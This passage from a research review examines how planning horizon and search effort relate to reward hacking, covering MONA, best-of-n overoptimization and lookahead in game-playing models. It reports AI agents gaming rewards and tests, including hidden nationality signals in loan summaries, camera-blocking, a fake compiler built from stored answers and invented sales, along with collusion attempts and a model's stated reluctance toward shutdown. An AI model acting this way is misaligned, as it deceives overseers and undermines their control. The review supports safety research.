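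The hack also changed during ordinary training, from what Farquhar and colleagues call a single-step hack to a multi-step one. To see how much it depended on coordination between the two steps, they had an untrained copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in training the copy did nearly as well as the agent, because a gloomy summary inclines almost any reader to reject. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned to read its own signals.

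Even that early hack relied on a delayed reward, since the agent slanted the summary in step one and received the reward in step two. MONA removed the incentive to slant the summary, although the hack required no skilled coordination between the steps. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive for hacks whose reward comes in a later step, whether or not that step takes any coordination.

### The gridworld and its horizon sweep

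The two language-model experiments have only two steps, so they can only compare a horizon of one with a horizon of two. The third setting, Camera Dropbox, allows much longer horizons because its episodes last up to 50 steps. It is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step.

The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then score with both. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, twice the length of an episode, so the hack increases the agent's total reward whenever there is time to complete it.

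Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration at horizons from 1 step to the full 50. Value iteration works backwards from the end of the horizon to find the best action in every situation, so search is complete at every horizon and the agent never misses a plan that its objective favours. They derived the approval from the future value of a policy that pushes in exactly one box.

With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 did not block the camera, but agents blocked it more often as the horizon grew. The researchers then added random errors to the approval, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 points. These errors are large, because moving one step closer to finishing raises the true value by only about 0.01. An agent that looks one step ahead can easily follow an error in the wrong direction, while one with a longer horizon can see the box reach the hole. With noisier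 approval, the agent therefore needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

An example with invented step counts shows where these ranges come from. Imagine a starting position from which the agent needs 6 steps to push in one box, or 15 steps to block the camera and push in both. Without any approval, the agent behaves as follows:

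| Horizon | Best plan the agent can see | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 steps | None that reaches the hole | Below 0 | Fails |
| 6 to 14 steps | Push in one box | 0.94 | Does the task |
| 15 steps or more | Block the camera, push in both | 1.85 | Hacks |

Accurate approval removes the first range because the agent no longer has to see the hole to head towards it, but noise brings the range back. The number of steps each plan takes depends on the starting position, so across many positions the behaviour shifts gradually as the horizon changes.

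Further tests changed the limits as this reasoning predicts. On larger grids, up to 7 × 7, both the task and the hack needed longer horizons. In another version, the agent had to use one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be without leading to the hack. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a developer won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, and so has to choose a conservative horizon.

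Without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Approval based on an overseer's poor foresight can therefore be less safe than no approval.

### Removing a hack the agent already knows

Value iteration works only in tiny environments, so the team also trained small neural networks in the gridworld with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released data. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent hacked 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

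A shorter horizon could produce this result by steering the agent away from ever trying the hack, or by no longer rewarding the hack once the agent tries it. To distinguish these explanations, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that always hacked. The network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a fresh network needed. Because this network did not have to find the hack through search, limiting search would have done nothing here, whereas changing the horizon was enough to stop the hacking.

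But a long horizon did not always produce the hack. In the first version of the PPO experiment, one of three ordinary runs never learned it. The researchers also built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more over a series of auctions by taking turns to win at a very low price. Agents with the longer horizon tried various forms of collusion, including opening bids that secretly signalled how much they could pay, but then settled into bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once.

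### What a short horizon did not prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that are rewarded immediately. In the test-writing task, the agent can get full marks in one step by writing code that recognizes each of its own tests and returns the expected answer. Only the length penalty discourages this. Each passed test adds 0.1 points and each character subtracts 0.002, so a special case longer than 50 characters loses more points than it gains.

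Farquhar and colleagues respond that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and that developers can shrink the step until an overseer can judge it. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. The step must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it, which they concede could be a severe limit for a very capable agent.

The more surprising failure came from the approval in a variant of the loan task. After each summary, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task, and they used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent still optimized only one step, but the approval for that step already included the later outcome. It therefore learned a two-step hack, going back to encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries because slanted summaries led the frozen copy to better-scoring decisions.

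The safety of MONA therefore depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways, from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
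| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack's reward without reporting the hack |
| Finishes the task personally and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Simulates the agent finishing the task | Almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Uses the reward the agent actually goes on to earn | Identical to ordinary training |

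The main language-model experiments used the second method. The ranking itself is mostly reasoning, since the team tested only a few points on it.

Developers can make approval more accurate by checking it against results, but each check brings back some of the incentive that MONA removes. A discount factor of zero in a training configuration is therefore weak evidence that an agent is short-sighted, and an inspector would also need to know where the rewards came from.

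### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one because it does not maximize the total. In the loan task, the method is meant to cause that loss. The loss matters when the agent misses good plans that the overseer would not have recognized. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. All three of their settings have a flawed reward, and none contains a good plan of this kind, so the experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose on a task whose reward is sound.

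The gridworld agent also received nearly ideal approval, which Heath replaced with a learned version. One simple classifier estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of a hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

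That gap is probably a poor estimate of the performance lost. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath raises both problems. Heath checked the 91.5% and 0.0% figures using DeepMind's own released data, not by independently retraining the agents.

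In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

### When a myopic objective produces far-sighted behaviour

The button example in *Open Problems with Myopia* raised the possibility that an agent might give up reward now for the benefit of its later self, even with a fully myopic goal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already run an experiment much like it. Their agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

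| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect, even though steady defection earns −½ per step and steady cooperation earns 0.

With a plain reinforcement learning algorithm at γ = 0, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and the discount factor were the same as before.

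Krueger and colleagues isolate two causes. One is that the outer process, which selects among agents, can work over a longer period than the agents' own objective. When they replaced the outer process with an algorithm that maximized total reward over a set period, the agents again learned to cooperate, but only if that period was longer than one step.

The other cause is a correlation between present and past behaviour. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selection on the latest reward alone can then favour cooperators. The researchers tested this without an outer process by using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. At γ = 0, 10 of 30 runs settled into cooperating most of the time. Without a special starting condition, which included an artificial memory of having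 defected and lost half a point, every agent learned to defect.

These environments are tiny, but the outer process resembles a familiar way of choosing software. A company might train several versions of the van's software with γ = 0, run each for a month and keep the one that delivered the most parcels. If one version happened to collect trailers, the company would probably select it. The month-long comparison would introduce the long horizon that the training objective lacked.

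Context swapping was a partial remedy. It moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to near its usual level in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement.

Context swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made the system more accurate and also caused larger shifts in users' interests. The extra shift appeared only in systems with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive even when training created it.

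### What a model already cares about

The MONA experiments are good evidence about what training reinforces, but much weaker evidence about how a large model behaves if it already has goals from elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from its own training. If earlier training has given a model a lasting character, it may pursue multi-step hacks anyway. During the accidental reversal in the loan task, the model kept avoiding any mention of nationality even when mentioning it would have been rewarded, which hints that such habits can be persistent.

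The network that unlearned its hack doesn't settle this worry. It was small, and MONA could train the hack away because blocking the camera lowered its score at every step. Some preparation doesn't lower the score. If two delivery routes score equally under a MONA objective, and one also passes a charging station where the van could store a spare battery, a model that earlier training had taught to value future deliveries could keep choosing that route. Nothing in the new training would discourage it.

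Krueger and colleagues draw the same general distinction between removing the incentive for a behaviour and prohibiting it. A developer who wants the van to avoid stockpiling would have to shorten the horizon and also penalize stockpiling, which requires an overseer who can recognize it.

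## Experiments that vary search effort

MONA does not prevent hacks that earn their reward in a single step, and more search should make those hacks more common. Researchers have studied this most closely with best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers that a language model gives to a prompt. Raising n increases search effort but keeps the planning horizon at one answer.

The score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions contain errors, so picking the top-scoring answer favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates.

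### How far best-of-n moves from the base policy

An exact formula gives the effect of raising n. We can rank every answer the base policy might write by its score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of an answer at rank x by n·xⁿ⁻¹. This factor is n at the top and close to 0 at the bottom, so the best of n draws tends to land near the top.

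The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n picks. Over those answers ln x averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. It is 0 at n = 1, about 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Once n is large, ten times as much search adds only about 2.3 nats.

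Behaviour can change a lot even when the distance is modest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that the reward model scores above everything else. The other answers have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The average quality of the answer selected from n samples is then 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| Answers compared (n) | Distance in nats | Chance of picking the trick | Average true quality |
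|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

More answers help at first, because the best honest answer improves. Beyond 31 answers, the growing chance of the trick outweighs further improvement, and by about 690 the average has fallen back to its starting value.

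### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall with trained reward models. Human judgements would have cost too much at this scale, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth instead. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those scores and used them to select outputs.

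As n increased, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. A simple curve fitted the true score:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, α measures how quickly selection raises the true score at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The true score starts at 0, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. If the true score peaked at n = 16 answers, it would return to 0 at about n = 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

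Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in true quality. If quality and scoring error are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is real, so more search still improves the answers, though by less than the score rises. For true quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being largest among the highest-scoring answers.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results under selection. The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the quality of its answers peaked at almost the same distance.

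To achieve the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n did. A limit in nats that is safe for one method could therefore be quite wrong for another.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a newer law that links performance to the KL distance and the accuracy of the reward model, which depends on how much preference data it was trained on. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. So no single value of n is always safe, and a developer whose reward model was trained on little preference data should stop searching earlier.

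### Searching hard without the fall

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under standard assumptions, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once as n grows. Since there is at most one turning point, a developer can look for it. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a sample of answers that have both reward-model scores and true scores.

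HedgeTune also works with two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so raising λ shifts it smoothly from choosing at random to always taking the top one. Like a quantilizer, it gives up some score to stay closer to the base policy. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates and takes the best. With uniformly distributed scores, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal trade-off between score and distance from the base policy. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, the tuned methods clearly beat ordinary best-of-n.

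These methods limit how hard the agent selects. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that still selects hard but changes the score, using pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle that lowers the scores of options whose value is uncertain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, but accuracy with the pessimistic score kept improving.

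That is encouraging for anyone who doesn't want to cap search, but it probably holds only when bad answers are unusual. A penalty for unfamiliar plans won't remove the plan to collect the trailer if the base policy already proposes it half the time.

### Searching for a program that passes the tests

Coding agents search over whole programs, which gives them room for more elaborate tricks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The gap between the two pass rates showed how far the visible tests overstated a program's quality.

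An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for revised versions and selected which ones to build on. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search and grew in several settings, and the most severe gaps often grew too. This suggests that the gaps didn't come from unfinished work, since more steps should then have closed them.

One search for a C compiler had already produced a genuine compiler when it found a program that scored better:

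| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The fake compiler recognized the visible test programs and returned outputs that the agent had computed in advance with a real compiler. The search strategy picked the fake compiler because it compared candidates only by their visible test scores. Extra search effort therefore led to a worse option. This didn't require a long planning horizon, because the fake compiler scored highly as soon as it existed.

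Deliberate tricks like this were rare, though. Most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together, which is poor engineering rather than cheating. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

### Thinking longer about shutdown

A reasoning model can also search by writing out its thoughts before it answers. Researchers vary this effort with a token budget or a setting such as "low" or "high". They have no equivalent way to keep the planning horizon fixed, and a model that thinks for longer may give more thought to later consequences. These experiments therefore separate the effects of search effort and planning horizon less well than those on best-of-n.

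*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models at several reasoning budgets, repeating each question three times per budget. One task, Survival Instinct, includes questions such as whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it because they have a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 it rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%.

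A question like this already states both answers, so extra thinking can't uncover a worse option, but it did change what Sonnet 4 considered. Without reasoning, the model tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often examined its own reactions and reported some reluctance, while doubting whether that reluctance was real. The model was only answering questions, so the result concerns stated preferences, not attempts to resist shutdown.

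Gema and colleagues also used 15 safety tasks and chose to analyse Survival Instinct because its pattern was clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. With that many tasks and nine models, some trends would appear by chance. Separately, o3-mini did worse with more reasoning on a task called Myopic Reward, which hints that effort might affect how a model treats immediate and later rewards. But the researchers couldn't inspect its reasoning.

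An ordinary prediction task shows more directly how reasoning can shift the weight a model gives to different factors. Claude Opus 4 had to predict the grades of 500 students from their habits. With no reasoning, it relied mostly on study hours, the best predictor. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This largely stopped when the prompt included other students' habits and actual grades. So longer reasoning can lead a model to give more weight to a plausible but wrong consideration when it has nothing to check it against.

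### Thinking longer about rules

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports the closest test of whether effort leads to reward hacking. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user didn't want. In one, the model had to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The checking program tested only the format, so a made-up answer would pass.

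The study compared low and high effort in six 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort was 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort was 16,000. Overall, all six models exploited the flaws more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced the behaviour. In a sales setting, with 100 runs for each result, a model could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. More effort made the Claude models do this less often and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do it more often.

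The Claude models behaved worst, or tied for worst, with reasoning switched off. A little reasoning seems to have helped them refrain, but more reasoning undid some of that benefit.

These settings probably understate what a harder search could find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made the exploits easy to carry out so that weaker models could attempt them. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt identifies the wrong answer that will score well. A model that searches harder therefore has little more to find, and the results mostly reflect how models respond to exploits they can already see.

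Training had a larger effect than search effort. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Lowering a model's thinking budget would not remove a tendency it acquired through this training.

Elsewhere, more thinking improved behaviour. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports a small follow-up experiment with five models at low, default and high effort. An instruction to pursue profit increased alignment failures in o4-mini by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment still resisted it at every effort level. With 10 trials per condition, the o4-mini result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that models answering hastily follow the most prominent instruction, and that more thinking lets them consider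 other obligations.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that reasoning consistently made several families of models more honest in moral dilemmas where honesty had a downside. The models' written reasoning often predicted their final choices poorly, so they may not have become more honest by noticing a rule against lying. Yuan and colleagues think part of the effect comes from the model's internal states, where honesty is the more stable default and generating more text moves the model towards it.

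*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a competitive game in which players could give up half a point to lie to an opponent. With thinking switched on, models were much better at lying when the opponent believed the truth, and at keeping the half point when the opponent was already mistaken.

These results may conflict because the tasks reward different things. In the game, lying at the right moment is good strategy, and thinking improves a model's strategy. The moral dilemmas give a model reasons both to be honest and to lie. Many settings in the exploitation study describe how the model will be scored, so thinking may draw its attention to the score. Researchers could test this explanation by running one scenario at several thinking budgets, with and without a description of the scoring rule.

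Stating a rule clearly can help a model follow it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its instructions included the refusal policy and it reasoned explicitly about that policy. But it doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the policy itself. Models can also break rules they recognize. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs, often using methods they had recognized as invalid. Prompts that drew attention to validity reduced the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

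### Systematic and erratic mistakes

If a model thinks at length and gives the same wrong answer 30 times, it might be pursuing the wrong goal, but it is harder to describe it as pursuing any goal if it gives many different wrong answers.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They measured incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

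Models' errors were more erratic, or incoherent, when they reasoned for longer. This was true even when a model attempted the same difficult science question repeatedly. The longer half of its attempts had greater incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. But when the researchers requested larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

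The budget results are better evidence of what extra effort does, because the researchers set the budget. A model that chooses to write more may do so because it's already confused. So the study gives little reason to think that letting a model think for longer would make it more erratic.

Erratic errors on these tasks also don't rule out systematic reward hacking, because the tasks had sound measures of success. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is wrong. With best-of-n and a flawed reward model, for example, more search makes the agent more consistently choose the same action that the reward model overrates.

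Extra samples can help if the agent averages them instead of selecting one. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging cancels random errors, whereas best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score and so tends to favour answers that were scored too high by mistake. The same increase in samples could therefore make an agent that averages more consistent, but make one that uses best-of-n more likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

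### Why token counts are a poor measure of search

A model could spend a thousand tokens comparing ten plans or checking one plan in detail. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes step-by-step reasoning, which adds depth, from repeated sampling, which adds breadth. It concludes that longer reasoning improves results only when the extra computation produces varied and relevant attempts and something judges them reliably.

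More effort can also mean more actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents at higher effort wrote more tokens over almost the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, they also took more turns. If misbehaviour increased on SWE-bench Verified, researchers couldn't tell from token counts alone whether it increased because the agent considered more options or because it had more opportunities to act.

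Sometimes the effort setting hardly changes how much an agent thinks. In the robotics experiments of *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. It used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller one, because it rarely came near either limit. A cap like this might look strict in a safety policy but not restrict the agent.

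The same model behaved differently in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which used forced-choice questions. There, the effort setting affected whether the model visibly reasoned. The model visibly reasoned in none of 720 answers at medium effort and in 21.8% at maximum effort. An average token count would not show that most answers at maximum effort involved no visible reasoning.

The reported number of thinking tokens may not match the reasoning text that researchers can inspect. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of 10,000 tokens in one example. Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the visible reasoning was almost as long, at about 354.

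Comparing tokens across models is even less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra used substantially fewer output tokens, so a shared token cap would restrict the less capable model more.

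## Depth against breadth in game-playing and language-model planners

A token count doesn't show whether a model compared many moves or followed one move many steps ahead. In a board game, researchers can tell by counting the moves the model mentions, because every move has a name. When Chen and colleagues did this in the four-in-a-row experiment, models that considered more moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no detectable difference.

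### Turning written reasoning into search trees

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, they can place a piece on any empty square. Chen and colleagues chose the game partly because it probably appears less often in training data than chess or Go, so models can rely less on memory.

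The tournament had 27 entrants, including a few models entered at two reasoning settings. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available. They produced 9,696 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it moves).

GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move the model had explicitly considered. A move the model might play is at depth 1, the opponent's reply is at depth 2, and the model's answer to that reply is at depth 3. Game researchers call each single move a ply. If a model considers two moves and imagines two replies to one of them, its search tree has a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2.

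An annotator transcribed 140 traces by hand to check whether GPT-5 tended to overlook deep moves, which would have made the models seem to plan less far ahead than they did. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth as the annotator in 98.6% of the traces and the same tree in 75%. It listed 158 moves at depth 3 or beyond, close to the annotator's 164.

The trees were shallow, with average maximum depths of 1.00 to 3.48 plies across the entrants and a mean of 1.78. Entrants that looked deeper also tended to consider more moves, so Chen and colleagues used a regression to predict win rate from both depth and breadth. The coefficient was 0.075 for breadth (p = 0.0025) and −0.015 for depth (p = 0.82), so depth did not measurably improve the prediction once breadth was included.

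With only 14 entrants and two related measures, this is better evidence that breadth matters than that depth doesn't. It also doesn't prove that breadth caused the wins, since a better-trained model might both play well and mention more moves. GPT-OSS-120B won more at its higher reasoning setting, which differences in training can't explain, but its whole search tree grew, so the comparison can't isolate breadth.

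### Which moves affected the choice

A language model could write out a long sequence of future moves and then ignore it when choosing what to play. To test whether this happens, Chen and colleagues built four simple models of how an entrant might choose its move. All four score a board by counting each player's unfinished lines and favouring pieces near the centre.

| Choice model | Moves it compares | What it scores |
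|---|---|---|
| No-tree | Every legal move | The board straight after the move |
| Myopic | Moves named in the trace | The board straight after the move |
| Full-tree | Moves named in the trace | The boards at the ends of the written lines, assuming each side picks its best option |
| Discount | Moves named in the trace | A blend of the immediate board and the deeper ones |

Suppose move A leads to a board worth 5 points, but the trace goes on to find a reply that makes it worth −10. Move B leads to a board worth 2 points, and 1 point after the best reply. The myopic model favours A and the full-tree model favours B. The discount model puts a weight γ on the deeper score, so A is worth 5 − 15γ and B is worth 2 − γ. It favours B once γ exceeds about 0.21. (This γ weights simulated positions, whereas a discount factor weights later rewards.)

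The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for every entrant with enough data to fit. On turns where the two disagreed and one was right, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every entrant.

They then tested cause and effect by deleting parts of three models' reasoning and having each model choose its move again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing only those paragraphs changed the move at most 2.1% of the time. They also removed everything about one candidate move, then put some of it back. The table shows how often each model changed its move.

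| Text put back after the deletion | Deleted text was about the chosen move | Deleted text was about a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The immediate look at the move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The immediate look and the deeper lookahead | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting the written discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the written reasoning affected the decision. Nearly all of the effect came from the immediate look at the move. Restoring the deeper lookahead lowered the rate of changed choices by at most 2.1 percentage points.

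This test may have a weakness. The model might have judged a move strong by looking deeper and recorded that judgment in a short paragraph. Restoring the paragraph would then restore the result of the lookahead without the lookahead. The fitted choice models don't have this weakness, and they support the same conclusion.

Chen and colleagues call the models' choices myopic, but a short lookahead is different from a discount factor of zero. The game gives no reward until someone completes a line, so an agent with a discount factor of zero, which values only the reward for its next move, would have no reason to prefer one move over another until it could win immediately. Three in a row is valuable only because of what may follow, so an agent that scores it highly is using a rough value function. These models therefore seem to have valued rewards beyond the next move, while choosing moves with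 a lookahead of about one ply.

### How far people look ahead

People playing the same game seem to plan differently from language models. Chen and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 study by van Opheusden and colleagues, who fitted a tree-search model to people's moves to infer how far ahead they had looked. The inferred depth was 4 to 6 plies and increased with expertise. The tree-search model predicted people's moves better than a myopic model did, while the reverse was true for language models.

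In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused that model to represent an experienced player. With its average fitted setting, the model expands the search tree 636 times before each move and reaches a depth of about five. People who are new to a game search much less deeply.

People can also adjust their planning depth to the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans with those of planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. At all eight levels of difficulty, people's behaviour best matched the planner that looked only as far ahead as the problem required.

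The figures of 1.78 plies for language models and 4 to 6 for people were measured in different ways. The first counts moves the language models wrote down, and a language model might look further ahead internally. The second depends on the assumptions of the fitted model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and that they studied only one game. Newer language models have also overtaken the ones they tested, and further training might have taught the newer ones to use deep lookahead better.

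### Shallow search in MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero learns a policy, a value function and a model of its environment, and uses all three to guide a tree search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) changed one part of this search at a time on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board.

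Limiting the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps during training, rather than leaving it unlimited, made little difference in most environments to how well the trained policy played without search. The number of simulations was fixed throughout. Deep trees helped in Ms. Pacman, Sokoban, Go and a robot-swinging task, but even in Sokoban and Go a depth of two gave reasonable results. In a simplified Pac-Man, deep trees made performance worse.

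The number of simulations strongly affected performance on every task, although too many made it worse on many of them. So search effort mattered more consistently than lookahead depth. The agents' planning horizon presumably stayed the same, because the value function at the ends of the branches still estimated all later reward.

An agent that searched only during training kept much of the benefit of search. Its median score was 90.3%, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%. An agent limited to one-step planning during training scored 46.7%. Limiting search only at deployment may therefore leave most of an agent's ability intact, although search at that stage strongly improved performance in Go and the robot-swinging task.

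Breadth could also be harmful. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search, which concentrates on moves its policy favours, with breadth-first search, which examines every option. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and picking the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than following the policy with no search. They suggest that the value function was least accurate for actions the policy rarely took, so a search that tried them all often picked an overrated one. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem when the reward model is flawed.

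### A far-sighted planner that looks two steps ahead

Lookahead depth can be much shorter than the planning horizon, as it is in a more recent planner. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (Tao and Wang, 2026) simulates a vehicle that drives around a field recharging 250 sensors before their batteries run out. At the start, the vehicle has about 1,125 possible stops. A neural network proposes up to 32 of them, a tree search simulates short sequences of stops, and a value function estimates how many sensors will still be working at the end of the run.

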